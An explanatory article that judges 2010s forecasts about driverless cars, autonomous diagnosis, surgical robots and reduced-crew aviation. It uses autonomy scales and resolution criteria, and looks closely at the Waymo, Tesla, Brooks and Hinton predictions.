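# How 2010s forecasts about autonomous driving, diagnosis, surgery and aviation have held up

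## Levels of autonomy and how a forecast is judged

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without a person guiding it from moment to moment. In the 2010s companies, scientists and analysts predicted when several such systems would arrive: cars without drivers, software that would take over the work of radiologists (the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans), robots that would perform surgery on their own, and airliners with one pilot or none. By December 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was carrying taxi passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, while European airliners still flew with two pilots. Many of the forecasts are hard to mark right or wrong, because forecasters used words such as "self-driving" without specifying which machine, in which places and with how much human help would count. People who agree that a forecast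 failed also disagree about whether to blame the machines, regulators, courts or customers.

### Safety-critical work

A domain is safety-critical when an ordinary error can injure or kill someone before anyone can correct it. The term describes the work rather than the machine. Using image-recognition software to look for tumours is safety-critical because missing one can kill the patient, but using the same kind of software to label holiday photographs is not, because a wrong label does no harm.

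A system that performs well on average can still be too unreliable to operate unsupervised. A car that handles 99.9% of junctions correctly has a 98% chance of completing a demonstration ride with 20 junctions without a mistake. If it meets 50 junctions a day in regular use, it will get one wrong about every 20 days. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the term *capability-reliability gap* for the difference between doing a task correctly most of the time and doing it dependably enough to be left alone.

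The gap closes slowly because the machine has to learn in situations where its errors hurt people. The essay compares driving with chess, which AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which supplied better data. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Testing beforehand does not remove the problem. Epic, which sells hospital-records software, built a tool to predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that looked accurate in internal validation but then missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool partly relied on a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

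### Scales of autonomy

The usual scale for cars has six levels and comes from an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six parallel levels for surgical and other medical robots.

| Level | Driving | Surgical robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human does all the driving; the car may warn or brake in an emergency | The robot reproduces the surgeon's own movements |
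| 1 | The system either steers or controls speed | The robot guides or steadies the tool while the surgeon keeps continuous control |
| 2 | The system does both; the driver watches the road and supervises | The robot performs a task that the surgeon starts and monitors, such as a row of stitches |
| 3 | The system does all the driving within set conditions; a person must take over on request | The robot works out a strategy; the surgeon approves it or picks another |
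| 4 | The system does all the driving within set conditions and deals with its own failures | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision |
| 5 | The system drives wherever a typical human driver could | The robot performs an entire operation with no human needed |

The big step on the driving scale is from level 3 to level 4. A level 3 car may ask its user to take over, while a level 4 car must cope without help, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, even if everyone inside is asleep. Both work only within an *operational design domain*, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed the system. The level does not specify how large that domain is. SAE International points out that driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have met the definition of level 4 for decades, so a forecast of "level 4 vehicles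 by 2020" that named no domain had already been met when it was made.

The manufacturer assigns a system's level according to what it intends the system to do, since no set of tests could determine the level. A prototype intended for level 4 therefore counts as level 4 even while a test driver sits ready to brake. A level 4 car may also stop in front of an object and wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is an empty bag. Under the standard, this is *remote assistance*, and the car still does all the driving. A remote worker who steers or brakes in real time is a driver, and the result does not count as automation. *Driverless* therefore means that no human in the vehicle is responsible for driving, though people elsewhere may still be helping.

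The surgical scale resembles the driving scale but measures something slightly different. Its upper levels depend on who makes the medical decisions, and a doctor still supervises at level 4, where a car has no supervisor. Researchers also disagree about how to rate existing robots. Yang and colleagues put robots that merely follow the surgeon's hand at level 0, whereas Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, start their scale at level 1 and put such robots there. Lee and colleagues put a robot that mills bone to an approved plan while the surgeon watches at level 3, but *Surgery 4.0* puts it at level 4, along with laser eye surgery. A forecast of level 4 surgical robots could therefore be right by the ratings in *Surgery 4.0* but wrong by those of Lee and colleagues, who found none at level 4 among 49 surgical robots that the US Food and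 Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes US doctors use for billing, has its own classification for diagnostic software. *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, has three classes. Assistive software points out relevant data, augmentative software derives a measure such as a risk score, and autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion by itself. For judging forecasts, two classes are more useful: *assistive software* produces output that a clinician must review, and *autonomous software* produces a result that stands without that review. The previous version, *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), made the same main distinction, requiring a physician's interpretation for the first two classes but not the third.

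Autonomous diagnosis in this sense dates back to at least April 2018, when the FDA authorized IDx-DR, according to the University of Iowa's *FDA’s first clearance of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2018). IDx-DR detects a diabetic eye disease with no person interpreting the results. A physician may still decide what happens after an autonomous diagnosis. At the lowest of the AMA's three autonomous levels, a physician accepts or rejects the software's recommendation, and at the highest, the software starts treatment and continues until a physician intervenes.

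In aviation, the scale is based on the number of pilots. European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet and on any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats (summarized in Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). The first step down is *extended minimum-crew operations* (eMCO), in which two pilots are aboard but one rests during part of the cruise while the other flies alone. The aim is to fly long routes with fewer pilots than they need now. *Single-pilot operations* (SiPO) would put one pilot aboard for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on both. The last step would be an airliner with no pilot aboard, which the research did not cover.

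### Four events that a forecast may name

A forecast has to specify an event as well as a machine. The earliest event is usually a demonstration in a laboratory, on a test track or on a chosen route, with the machine's makers watching. The first permitted service with no human in charge is a much bigger step, even if it covers only one district or one disease. A forecast of wide use has to give a number for the scale it predicts. A profession may never disappear, even where the machine is widely used, because most jobs include tasks that the machine does not do, and a cheaper service may attract more customers.

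A *capability forecast* predicts what a machine will be able to do, and a demonstration can settle it. A *deployment forecast* predicts regular use on real roads, patients or flights. Forecasters in the 2010s often mixed the two. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement about radiologists, for instance, combined a claim about what software would soon do with advice about whom to train. The Knight First Amendment Institute similarly distinguishes the invention of a method, its development into products, their adoption by people or firms, and their spread through society, and argues that each stage has its own speed limit.

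The roboticist Rodney Brooks separated demonstrations from products in the predictions he published on 1 January 2018. He predicted that a robot able to deal with the steps and clutter of almost any American home would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and sold at an affordable price no earlier than 2035.

An invented forecast, "Driverless taxis will have arrived in American cities by the end of 2025," can be judged true or false depending on what "arrived" means. If a demonstration is enough, the forecast came true years early. If "arrived" means a first permitted service, it also came true, since Waymo had service in five major cities in 2025, according to Brooks's mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. If it means wide use, the verdict depends on the threshold. Brooks had chosen 50 of the 100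 biggest US cities, and by that threshold the forecast missed by a factor of ten. If it means that nobody would drive a taxi for a living any more, the forecast was wrong.

### The binding constraint

Late deployment has four main possible causes. *Technical reliability* concerns whether the machine does the work dependably enough, and *regulation* concerns whether the authorities allow it. *Liability* covers who pays when the machine does harm and whether anyone will insure that risk. *Cost and demand* covers whether the machine is cheaper or better than the people it replaces and whether customers want it.

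All four obstacles can be present at once, so listing them explains little. The *binding constraint* at a given time and place is the obstacle whose removal, with everything else unchanged, would have brought regular use forward the most.

If a city had banned driverless cars in 2016, when every available car still needed human help several times a day, lifting the ban alone would not have led to deployment. Perfecting the cars would not have either, unless the city then reconsidered the ban. When two obstacles are each enough to stop deployment, the test gives no single answer, and it is more accurate to describe them as jointly binding. Ten years later, the cars might be good enough and the ban might be the only remaining obstacle. If the city then lifted it, the price of the vehicles might become the next limit. A neighbouring city that never had a ban could have reached that point years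 earlier with identical cars.

Regulation and reliability are hardest to separate as constraints when a rule requires proof of safety. EASA wants eMCO to be at least as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls, and concluded that nobody can sufficiently demonstrate this with present cockpit designs. One difficulty is detecting when a pilot flying alone falls ill. Rutten and colleagues cite a simulation study in which a fellow pilot noticed after 90 seconds on average, and they found no monitoring equipment as accurate as a human colleague. Regulation looks like the binding constraint because airlines could start sooner if the agency dropped its demand, but reliability also matters, since a good enough monitor would remove one of the agency's reasons to refuse.

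A reasonable way to separate the two is to hold the required level of safety fixed and ask whether faster approval would help. It would not help eMCO, because manufacturers cannot yet show the agency that it meets that level. But the problem may partly be a lack of evidence rather than poor performance. Manufacturers gave Rutten and colleagues no details of the systems meant to support the handover between a resting pilot and a flying one, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work.

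Regulation can also hold back a technology by making it more expensive to bring to market. Yang and colleagues cite a survey that put the average cost of bringing a medical device to the US market at about $31 million by the ordinary route and $94 million by the strict route for high-risk devices, which some future medical robots may have to take. If a start-up gives up because of the second figure, the obstacle is both regulatory and financial. An outsider also can't tell why a machine is limited just by looking at its limits. SAE International notes that a company may restrict where its cars operate for reasons of revenue or risk management as well as for technical ones. Since nobody can rerun the 2010s under different rules, the evidence has to come from comparisons, such as places that regulated similar machines differently, or machines that were permitted but still little used.

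### Marking a forecast

A *resolution criterion* is the observable event that decides whether a forecast came true. It works best when fixed in advance, but even careful forecasters encounter cases their criteria don't cover. Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 major US cities before 2028, and by "driverless" he meant cars without remote human help. In 2026 he decided to count services like Waymo's, in which remote staff can intervene. This made his prediction easier to refute, but he still judged it safe. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would operate in a major US city before 2032. Under the looser definition, that prediction may already be wrong.

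A forecast that something will happen "by" a certain year fails if the event comes later, while a "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event comes earlier. Brooks now thinks his "no earlier than" dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark them as "not wrong".

A precise criterion can also fail to measure what the question is about. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute gives an example from Metaculus, a forecasting website, where forecasters gave "human-machine intelligence parity" a 95% chance by 2040. The test for parity was a set of exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. The essay argues that exam results do not show whether a machine could replace a professional.

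When a forecaster states a probability, the *Brier score* measures how far off it was. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities $p_i$ and the outcomes $o_i$, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Someone who gives 60% to an event that does not happen scores $0.6^2 = 0.36$; if it does happen, the score is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If the true chance of an event is $q$, the expected score for stating $p$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest when $p = q$. The second term comes from chance and cannot be removed by skill, so a single bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster.

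The Brier score also works for forecasts about dates. Suppose someone gives a driverless service a 10% chance of opening by 2020, 50% by 2025 and 90% by 2030, and it opens in 2027. The three scores are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.09. Company announcements usually give a year but no probability, so computing a Brier score for them requires guessing how sure the speaker was.

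## Driving: dated forecasts and the deployment record

Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009, and by 2012 its executives were telling the public when to expect them. Carmakers and taxi companies soon announced their own dates. Almost none of these forecasters gave a probability, so the Brier score is of little use here. Most did name an event and a year, so their forecasts can still be checked. The table compares the best-known optimistic forecasts with those of two sceptics.

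| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google, September 2012 | "Ordinary people" will experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Met with a test driver aboard; about three years late without one |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy | About the end of 2017 | Missed |
| Steven Shladover, engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, June 2016 | No car able to drive in every situation for decades | Around 2075 | Holding |
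| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume level 4 car working in a commercial ride service | 2021 | Missed; Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, president of the taxi-app company Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed |
| Zimmer, same essay | Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
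| RethinkX, a think tank, May 2017 | Fleets of self-driving electric cars provide 95% of US passenger miles | 2030 | Not yet due; very far off |
| General Motors (GM), November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Missed |
| Rodney Brooks, January 2018 | No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before the date given | 2028 | Holding |
| Brooks, January 2018 | No driverless taxi with free choice of stops in a major US city before the date given | 2032 | Disputed |
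| Waymo, March and May 2018 | Orders for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans | Jaguars by about 2020 | About 4,000 cars in October 2026 |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis (taxis that drive themselves) | 2020 | Missed |

Brin came closest of the optimists, partly because he promised little. When California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars, Brin said people could "count on one hand" the years until the public experienced them. Google's project, by then called Waymo, began giving rides to selected families around Phoenix, Arizona, in April 2017. That was within five years of his forecast, but the cars had an employee at the wheel. Members of the public could not ride without an employee at the wheel until October 2020.

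GM and Ford promised large, working driverless services. GM's subsidiary Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in 2022, three years later than GM had promised. According to Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Cruise was the first company with a regular service in the downtown of a major American city. It stopped operating in late 2023, after California withdrew its permits, and GM closed the business in December 2024. Ford gave up without ever opening a driverless service to the public. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, the year Zimmer had expected self-driving cars to provide most of its rides.

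Musk's 2019 forecast rested on a different business plan from the others. Tesla had already sold hundreds of thousands of cars, and Musk expected a software update to turn them into taxis that could earn money while their owners slept. He added that regulators would not allow this everywhere. Even allowing for that, the forecast was wrong, because seven years later Tesla's own taxis still had staff inside them or following behind.

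Two of the entries are harder to score. RethinkX counted its ten years from the date regulators approved self-driving cars, which it expected around 2021, but American states give permission separately and there has been no single approval date. Waymo ordered "up to" a certain number of vehicles, so it broke no promise by buying fewer, but the orders still show what it expected. It said that 20,000 Jaguars could provide a million trips a day, and in late 2026 it was providing roughly a fourteenth of that.

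Brooks also keeps a chart of 20 predictions that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he judged that none had come true, either on time or late. His judgment that none came true late depends on whether Waymo's service counts as self-driving, which he doubts.

Forecasts of when something would first happen tended to be wrong by a few years, while forecasts of scale were wrong by a factor of ten or far more. Adding three years to the dates in the 2017 announcements would have given a tolerable estimate of when driverless taxis would first appear, but a very poor one of how many there would be.

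### Waymo from 2020 to 2026

Waymo's first public driverless service covered suburbs of Phoenix, where the roads are wide and the weather is mostly dry. It grew slowly for more than three years. Paid rides then rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 across ten cities in March 2026, according to The Machine Herald's *Waymo Crosses 500,000 Weekly Paid Rides Across 10 U.S. Cities* (2026). The article's last figure comes from the news site TechCrunch.

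Waymo expected to double its weekly trips to a million by the end of 2026. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, promised this in 2025, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. In February 2026 she repeated the target and specified paid rides in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). This is an unusually good deployment forecast because it gives a number, a unit, a country and a date.

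Waymo is very likely to miss it. On 4 November the investment-research firm Sacra still put the figure at "more than 500,000" a week, the same as in March. Waymo discloses only round milestones, so the true number may be well above that. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a median forecast of 650,000 for the figure Alphabet would report for the last quarter of 2026, with a one-in-four chance of 780,000 or more.

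The size of Waymo's fleet suggests why a million rides a week was going to be difficult. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the company had about 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At 500,000 rides a week, each car gives about 18 rides a day. A million rides would require about 36 a day from the same cars, or 18 a day from twice as many. Waymo planned to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, according to the Reuters summary in Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026), which would be enough for a million rides at the current rate per car. But in mid-October it had ten weeks left to double its fleet.

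Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May 2026 after a number of safety incidents, as Brooks records. This shrank the operational design domain of a service that was already running, a possibility no forecast of the 2010s had allowed for. The withdrawal seems to have reduced ridership in California. According to data from the state's regulator, analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), weekly rides in the state reached 330,400 in April, fell to about 315,000 in June and averaged around 288,000 in July and August. Waymo began returning to freeways at the end of July, and weekly rides rose to 357,000 in September.

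That was a record, though only 8% above the April peak. Hubbard points out that the timing of the dip fits the freeway withdrawal, but the regulator's data cannot prove the cause. More cars alone might not have closed the gap, since California's Waymos drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides.

#### Counting cities

Counts of Waymo's cities in autumn 2026 differ slightly. When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported a total of 14 cities, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reported 13 metropolitan areas. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported 15 cities by the end of October, and 15 more American cities that Waymo listed as "up next".

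A city on the list may have a small service that few residents can use. In October 2026 Waymo covered 24 square miles in Las Vegas. Almost a year earlier, it had announced driverless service across a continuous 260 square miles around San Francisco. Waymo also admits riders gradually. It did not let everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa download the app and hail a car until 14 October, although it had been carrying some passengers in each city for weeks or months. The date when a forecast of "service in a city" comes true therefore depends on how much of the city the service must cover and how many residents must be able to use it.

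Most of the rides are in California. Its 357,000 weekly rides were about 70% of the national total if that total was near 500,000 in early autumn, and more than half even if it was 650,000.

Waymo's share of American ride-hailing is still tiny. Lyft, much the smaller of the two big American ride-hailing companies, reported nearly 250 million rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 19 million a week across the United States and Canada. Waymo's half a million weekly rides are under 3% of Lyft's volume, and probably less than 1% of the whole market. Its share of all driving is smaller still. Paid rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard. If rides elsewhere are about as long, Waymo carries passengers some 110 million miles a year, while Americans drive more than three trillion. That is about one mile in 30,000, compared with the 95% that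 RethinkX expected by 2030.

### Other companies and other vehicles

Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October of that year Musk said the Austin fleet would reach 500 by the end of December. By November he was speaking of doubling it to about 60. According to Brooks, he also planned to open in six more cities by the end of the year and opened in none of them. Missing a target by a factor of eight over two or three months is a worse miss than most of the 2016 forecasts, which looked several years ahead. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis all still had a human driver sitting in them or driving right behind.

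Zoox, which Amazon owns, has come closer to what Ford described in 2016. Its vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals and carry passengers in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the end of 2025, the rides were free and open only to people who had applied for them. Zoox had expanded its San Francisco service area by mid-2026, but Brooks still didn't consider the service really available to the public.

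China is the only other country with driverless taxis on a comparable scale. The internet company Baidu said its Apollo Go service passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, which was Waymo's level six months earlier. Pony.ai, a smaller competitor, ended 2025 with more than a thousand vehicles. The American forecasters of the 2010s mostly wrote about American cities, so these services do not change the marks in the table. They do show that Waymo is not the only company able to run driverless taxis on a large scale.

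Trucks are further behind. Aurora, an American developer, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody aboard in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. If the observer has no responsibility for driving, the truck still counts as driverless, but the company doesn't save on wages.

In 2012, most people imagined that they would own a self-driving car. Brooks recalls that the phrase suggested a family car that anyone could tell where to go, whereas it now refers to taxis. The cars sold to private buyers can do much less than people imagined. Mercedes-Benz began selling a level 3 system in Germany in 2022, at first for slow motorway traffic, and the driver has to take over on request. Tesla's customers can buy software that steers, brakes and changes lanes while they supervise it. Tesla's plan for owners to rent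 out their cars as taxis faded in 2024, when Musk announced that the service would use a purpose-built vehicle instead.

The shift from selling driverless cars to running driverless taxis explains some of the optimists' errors. A taxi company can choose its streets, inspect its cars every night and keep staff on call. A driverless car sold to a family has to work wherever the family goes, for years, with no engineer nearby. Forecasts such as Musk's required a car that could do this, whereas Waymo has succeeded in running a taxi service.

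### The dispute over Brooks's 2032 forecast

Brooks forecast that no driverless taxi service would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within part of a city. He explained that he meant the kind of service Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already provided. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date, but he has not marked the forecast as wrong.

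Brooks's main reason is that people help the cars. He argues that when everyone was promising self-driving taxis, they meant cars that would drive to a given destination with no further human input. He describes a Waymo on his steep street that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back. It then stopped for a while, turned round in stages and left. Brooks infers that a human had by then told it which way to go.

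A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that Waymo's driverless cars still sometimes relied on people. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human to confirm that this was safe, which a taxi driver would not have needed to do. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. Waymo later said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

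Brooks's second reason for withholding a verdict is the word "arbitrary" in the forecast. Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. This reason seems weak, because human drivers also stop round the corner when the kerb is full, and the forecast allowed for a restricted area.

The case against Brooks begins with his forecast, which did not mention remote assistance. Brooks writes that such help is "not what level 4 promises". Executives may have used the term that way, but SAE International's standard permits remote assistance at that level. California's rules for testing cars without a driver, which took effect in April 2018 after a long public consultation, required companies to maintain a link between each car and a remote operator. A specialist writing in January 2018 could therefore have known that the first driverless taxis would have remote human help.

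Brooks reported a belief that Waymo's cars called for remote help every few miles. The Californian figures for the third quarter of 2026 list 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car, which Hubbard works out as 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or one about every 200 miles. The two figures may not be comparable, because a count of stops could leave out questions that staff answered while a car kept moving. But if the regulator's count is even roughly complete, Waymo's cars drive themselves, in the ordinary sense, for nearly all of their time in service.

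Brooks has also weakened his position by counting services with remote assistance towards his forecast about 50 cities. If Waymo counts as driverless for that forecast, it is hard to see why it should not count for his 2032 forecast, which was wrong on its plain wording.

Brooks's objection still matters, because a car that needs help every 200 miles has not closed the capability-reliability gap. A family that drove one 10,000 miles a year would have to wait for help about once a week. Waymo launched its service anyway by paying people to help the cars when needed. The optimists had assumed that cars would soon need no help, and Brooks had based his forecast date on a car that needed none. Neither had considered how much help a company could afford to provide. Brooks now considers the rate of human intervention the key measure for the industry, because it will determine whether driverless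 taxis make money.

Every forecast has to be judged by the same definition of "driverless". If Waymo's cars qualify, Brin and GM were about three years early and Brooks was wrong about 2032. Brooks may also have been wrong, by less than three months, in forecasting that no driverless taxi service would open in a major American city before 2021, even one with fixed stops and restrictions on weather and hours. Waymo opened its service in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. If cars with remote helpers do not count, both of Brooks's forecasts stand, but Brin's "ordinary people" still cannot get a driverless ride, and every company that promised a driverless service in the 2010s has failed to deliver one, rather than delivering it late.

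The verdict on the forecasts about scale is the same under either definition. Zimmer's forecast of a majority of Lyft rides and Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis are wrong even if every Waymo counts. Brooks's forecast about 50 cities also looks likely to hold, although Waymo has expanded faster than he expected. In mid-2026 he thought Waymo would reach ten cities that year, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. It reached about 15, so it needs to grow a little more than threefold. Opening in all 15 cities it lists as next would bring the total to about 30.

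## Diagnosis: dated forecasts and the deployment record

The best-known forecasts in medicine came from scientists and investors, and many were about other people's jobs, whereas the companies that promised driverless cars were forecasting their own products. The boldest medical forecasts were about radiologists, because much of their work is finding disease in digital images, and image recognition was improving quickly.

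| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinod Khosla, venture capitalist, January 2012 | A phone assistant gives a far more accurate medical opinion than the average physician | 2022 to 2027 | Phones give such opinions; whether they are that accurate is unsettled |
| Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel, physicians, September 2016 | Machine learning displaces much of the work of radiologists and pathologists | Years, not decades | Not for radiologists after ten years |
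| Geoffrey Hinton, October 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Met for many single findings, not for the full range of scans |
| Khosla, 2017 | AI makes radiologists obsolete | 2022 | Missed |
| Khosla, June 2019 | Any radiologist still practising will be killing patients | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Hinton, July 2025 | AI interprets most scans and radiologists check the results | Roughly 2031 | Not yet due |
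| Curtis Langlotz, radiologist at Stanford, December 2025 | AI cuts the hours radiologists work by 33% | 2030 | Not yet due |

### Forecasts about doctors in general

Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made dated forecasts in the Khosla Ventures article *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?* (January 2012). He expected software to give patients a second opinion in three to seven years. Within 10 to 15 years, he expected a descendant of Apple's voice assistant Siri to give him a better opinion than the average physician of 2012, if investment continued and the American Medical Association did not block the technology. He wrote that people would eventually not need the average doctor at all.

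The last of these claims became a slogan. Liu (2012), a primary-care doctor who heard Khosla speak that August, reported it in *Vinod Khosla* as a forecast that technology would replace 80% of doctors. Khosla later gave a milder version in *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do*, saying that software would take over most of the tasks but would not replace physicians entirely.

Khosla also pushed back his date for radiologists. In 2017 he said AI would make them obsolete in five years. In 2019, according to AuntMinnieEurope, a news site for radiologists, he said that any radiologist still practising in ten years would be "killing patients every day". His forecast about phones has held up better. By 2026 people could describe their symptoms to a chatbot on a phone and get a likely diagnosis, which is roughly what he had imagined.

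Khosla was optimistic partly because of Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He thought that, with enough data, 90% of medical diagnosis would be easier than the quiz. IBM marketed Watson to hospitals as a way to advise doctors on cancer treatment rather than replace them, but even that went badly. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas shelved its Watson project after spending $62 million, and IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

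### Forecasts about radiologists

Obermeyer and Emanuel made their forecast in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 2016. AuntMinnie's *Will machine learning turn radiologists into losers?* (2016) reports that they expected hospitals to feed images directly to algorithms, and patient-safety campaigners to prefer the algorithms to humans. They wrote that machine learning would "displace much of the work" of radiologists and of pathologists who examine tissue, which left open how many would keep their jobs. Ten years later, however, radiologists have more scans to read than before.

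Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, told *The Economist* that a specialised radiologist might be in greater danger of being replaced than the radiologist's own executive assistant, according to Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence*. In November 2017 his group announced CheXNet, a program trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. In the group's test, it detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Ng asked on Twitter whether radiologists should be worried about their jobs. He gave no date for their replacement, and the CheXNet result covered one disease on one kind of image.

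The radiologist Saurabh Jha and the cardiologist Eric Topol were more cautious. In the medical journal *JAMA* in late 2016, they advised radiologists to hand simple tasks to computers, such as screening CT scans for lung cancer. Radiologists who did so could avoid being replaced, according to the summary in *Radiologists and Pathologists as 'Information Specialists'*. Hospitals have done something fairly close to this, mostly buying software for narrow tasks and leaving the radiologist in charge. Jha and Topol also proposed merging radiology and pathology into one specialty, according to AuntMinnie's *Should radiologists and pathologists unite to master AI?*, but that has not happened.

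### Hinton's statement

In October 2016, Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists immediately. He said it was obvious that deep learning, the method behind modern image recognition, would outperform them within five years. The New Republic quotes the qualification that followed: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

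The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that he found the argument compelling and that neither of the other two AI pioneers on stage objected. Hinton seems to have made the same claim at least twice. He told Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*, that he had said it at a hospital, where it "did not go down too well". By 2026 he remembered only the hospital lecture and did not think he had made a public statement, although a video of the conference had circulated for years.

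Gans separates Hinton's prediction, which lay within Hinton's expertise, from his advice about training radiologists, which also depended on how hospitals work. Hinton predicted both what AI would be able to do and by when.

#### Better than radiologists

The capability forecast is easy to defend if "better" means better at detecting one condition on one type of scan. CheXNet met that standard about a year after Hinton spoke, at least in its makers' test. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that several companies have since released products that detect hundreds of diseases and beat radiologists on benchmark tests.

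But a radiologist has to notice any abnormality on a scan, including ones nobody asked about. Mousa explains that most radiology products answer a single question, such as whether a chest CT shows lung nodules. To cover even a modest part of a day's work with software, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs. Many products also become less accurate when used at a new hospital.

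A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed judging the forecast by whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, apart from any legal requirement to have a doctor. The forecast clearly fails that test, partly because some radiologists also perform procedures, such as blocking a blood vessel while watching it on a screen. The test is stricter than what Hinton says he meant, which was only the reading of images.

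A fairer test is whether one system can read the full mix of scans that reaches a radiologist as well as the radiologist can. The products that hospitals were using in 2025 could not. General models, which handle many organs and diseases at once, are the most likely to match the radiologist. In September 2026 the journal *Science* published such a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026), but a published model is still far from regular use on patients.

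#### Five years, perhaps ten

Hinton's five-year forecast ran to October 2021 and his ten-year forecast to October 2026. The forecast came true for single findings in less than five years, but after ten years no product in regular use could interpret the full range of scans.

Hinton called the result "completely obvious" within five years, then allowed that it might take ten. The second date makes his forecast harder to score, and because he didn't say how likely he thought each was, we can't calculate a Brier score.

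#### Stop training radiologists

The advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. Radiology training in the United States takes five or six years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the supply of new radiologists would have started to run out in about 2022. Instead, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, as Mousa reports.

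Hospitals still could not find enough radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an economist's estimate that the number of active American radiologists grew by about 10% in ten years. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. In May 2026 a recruitment platform counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days.

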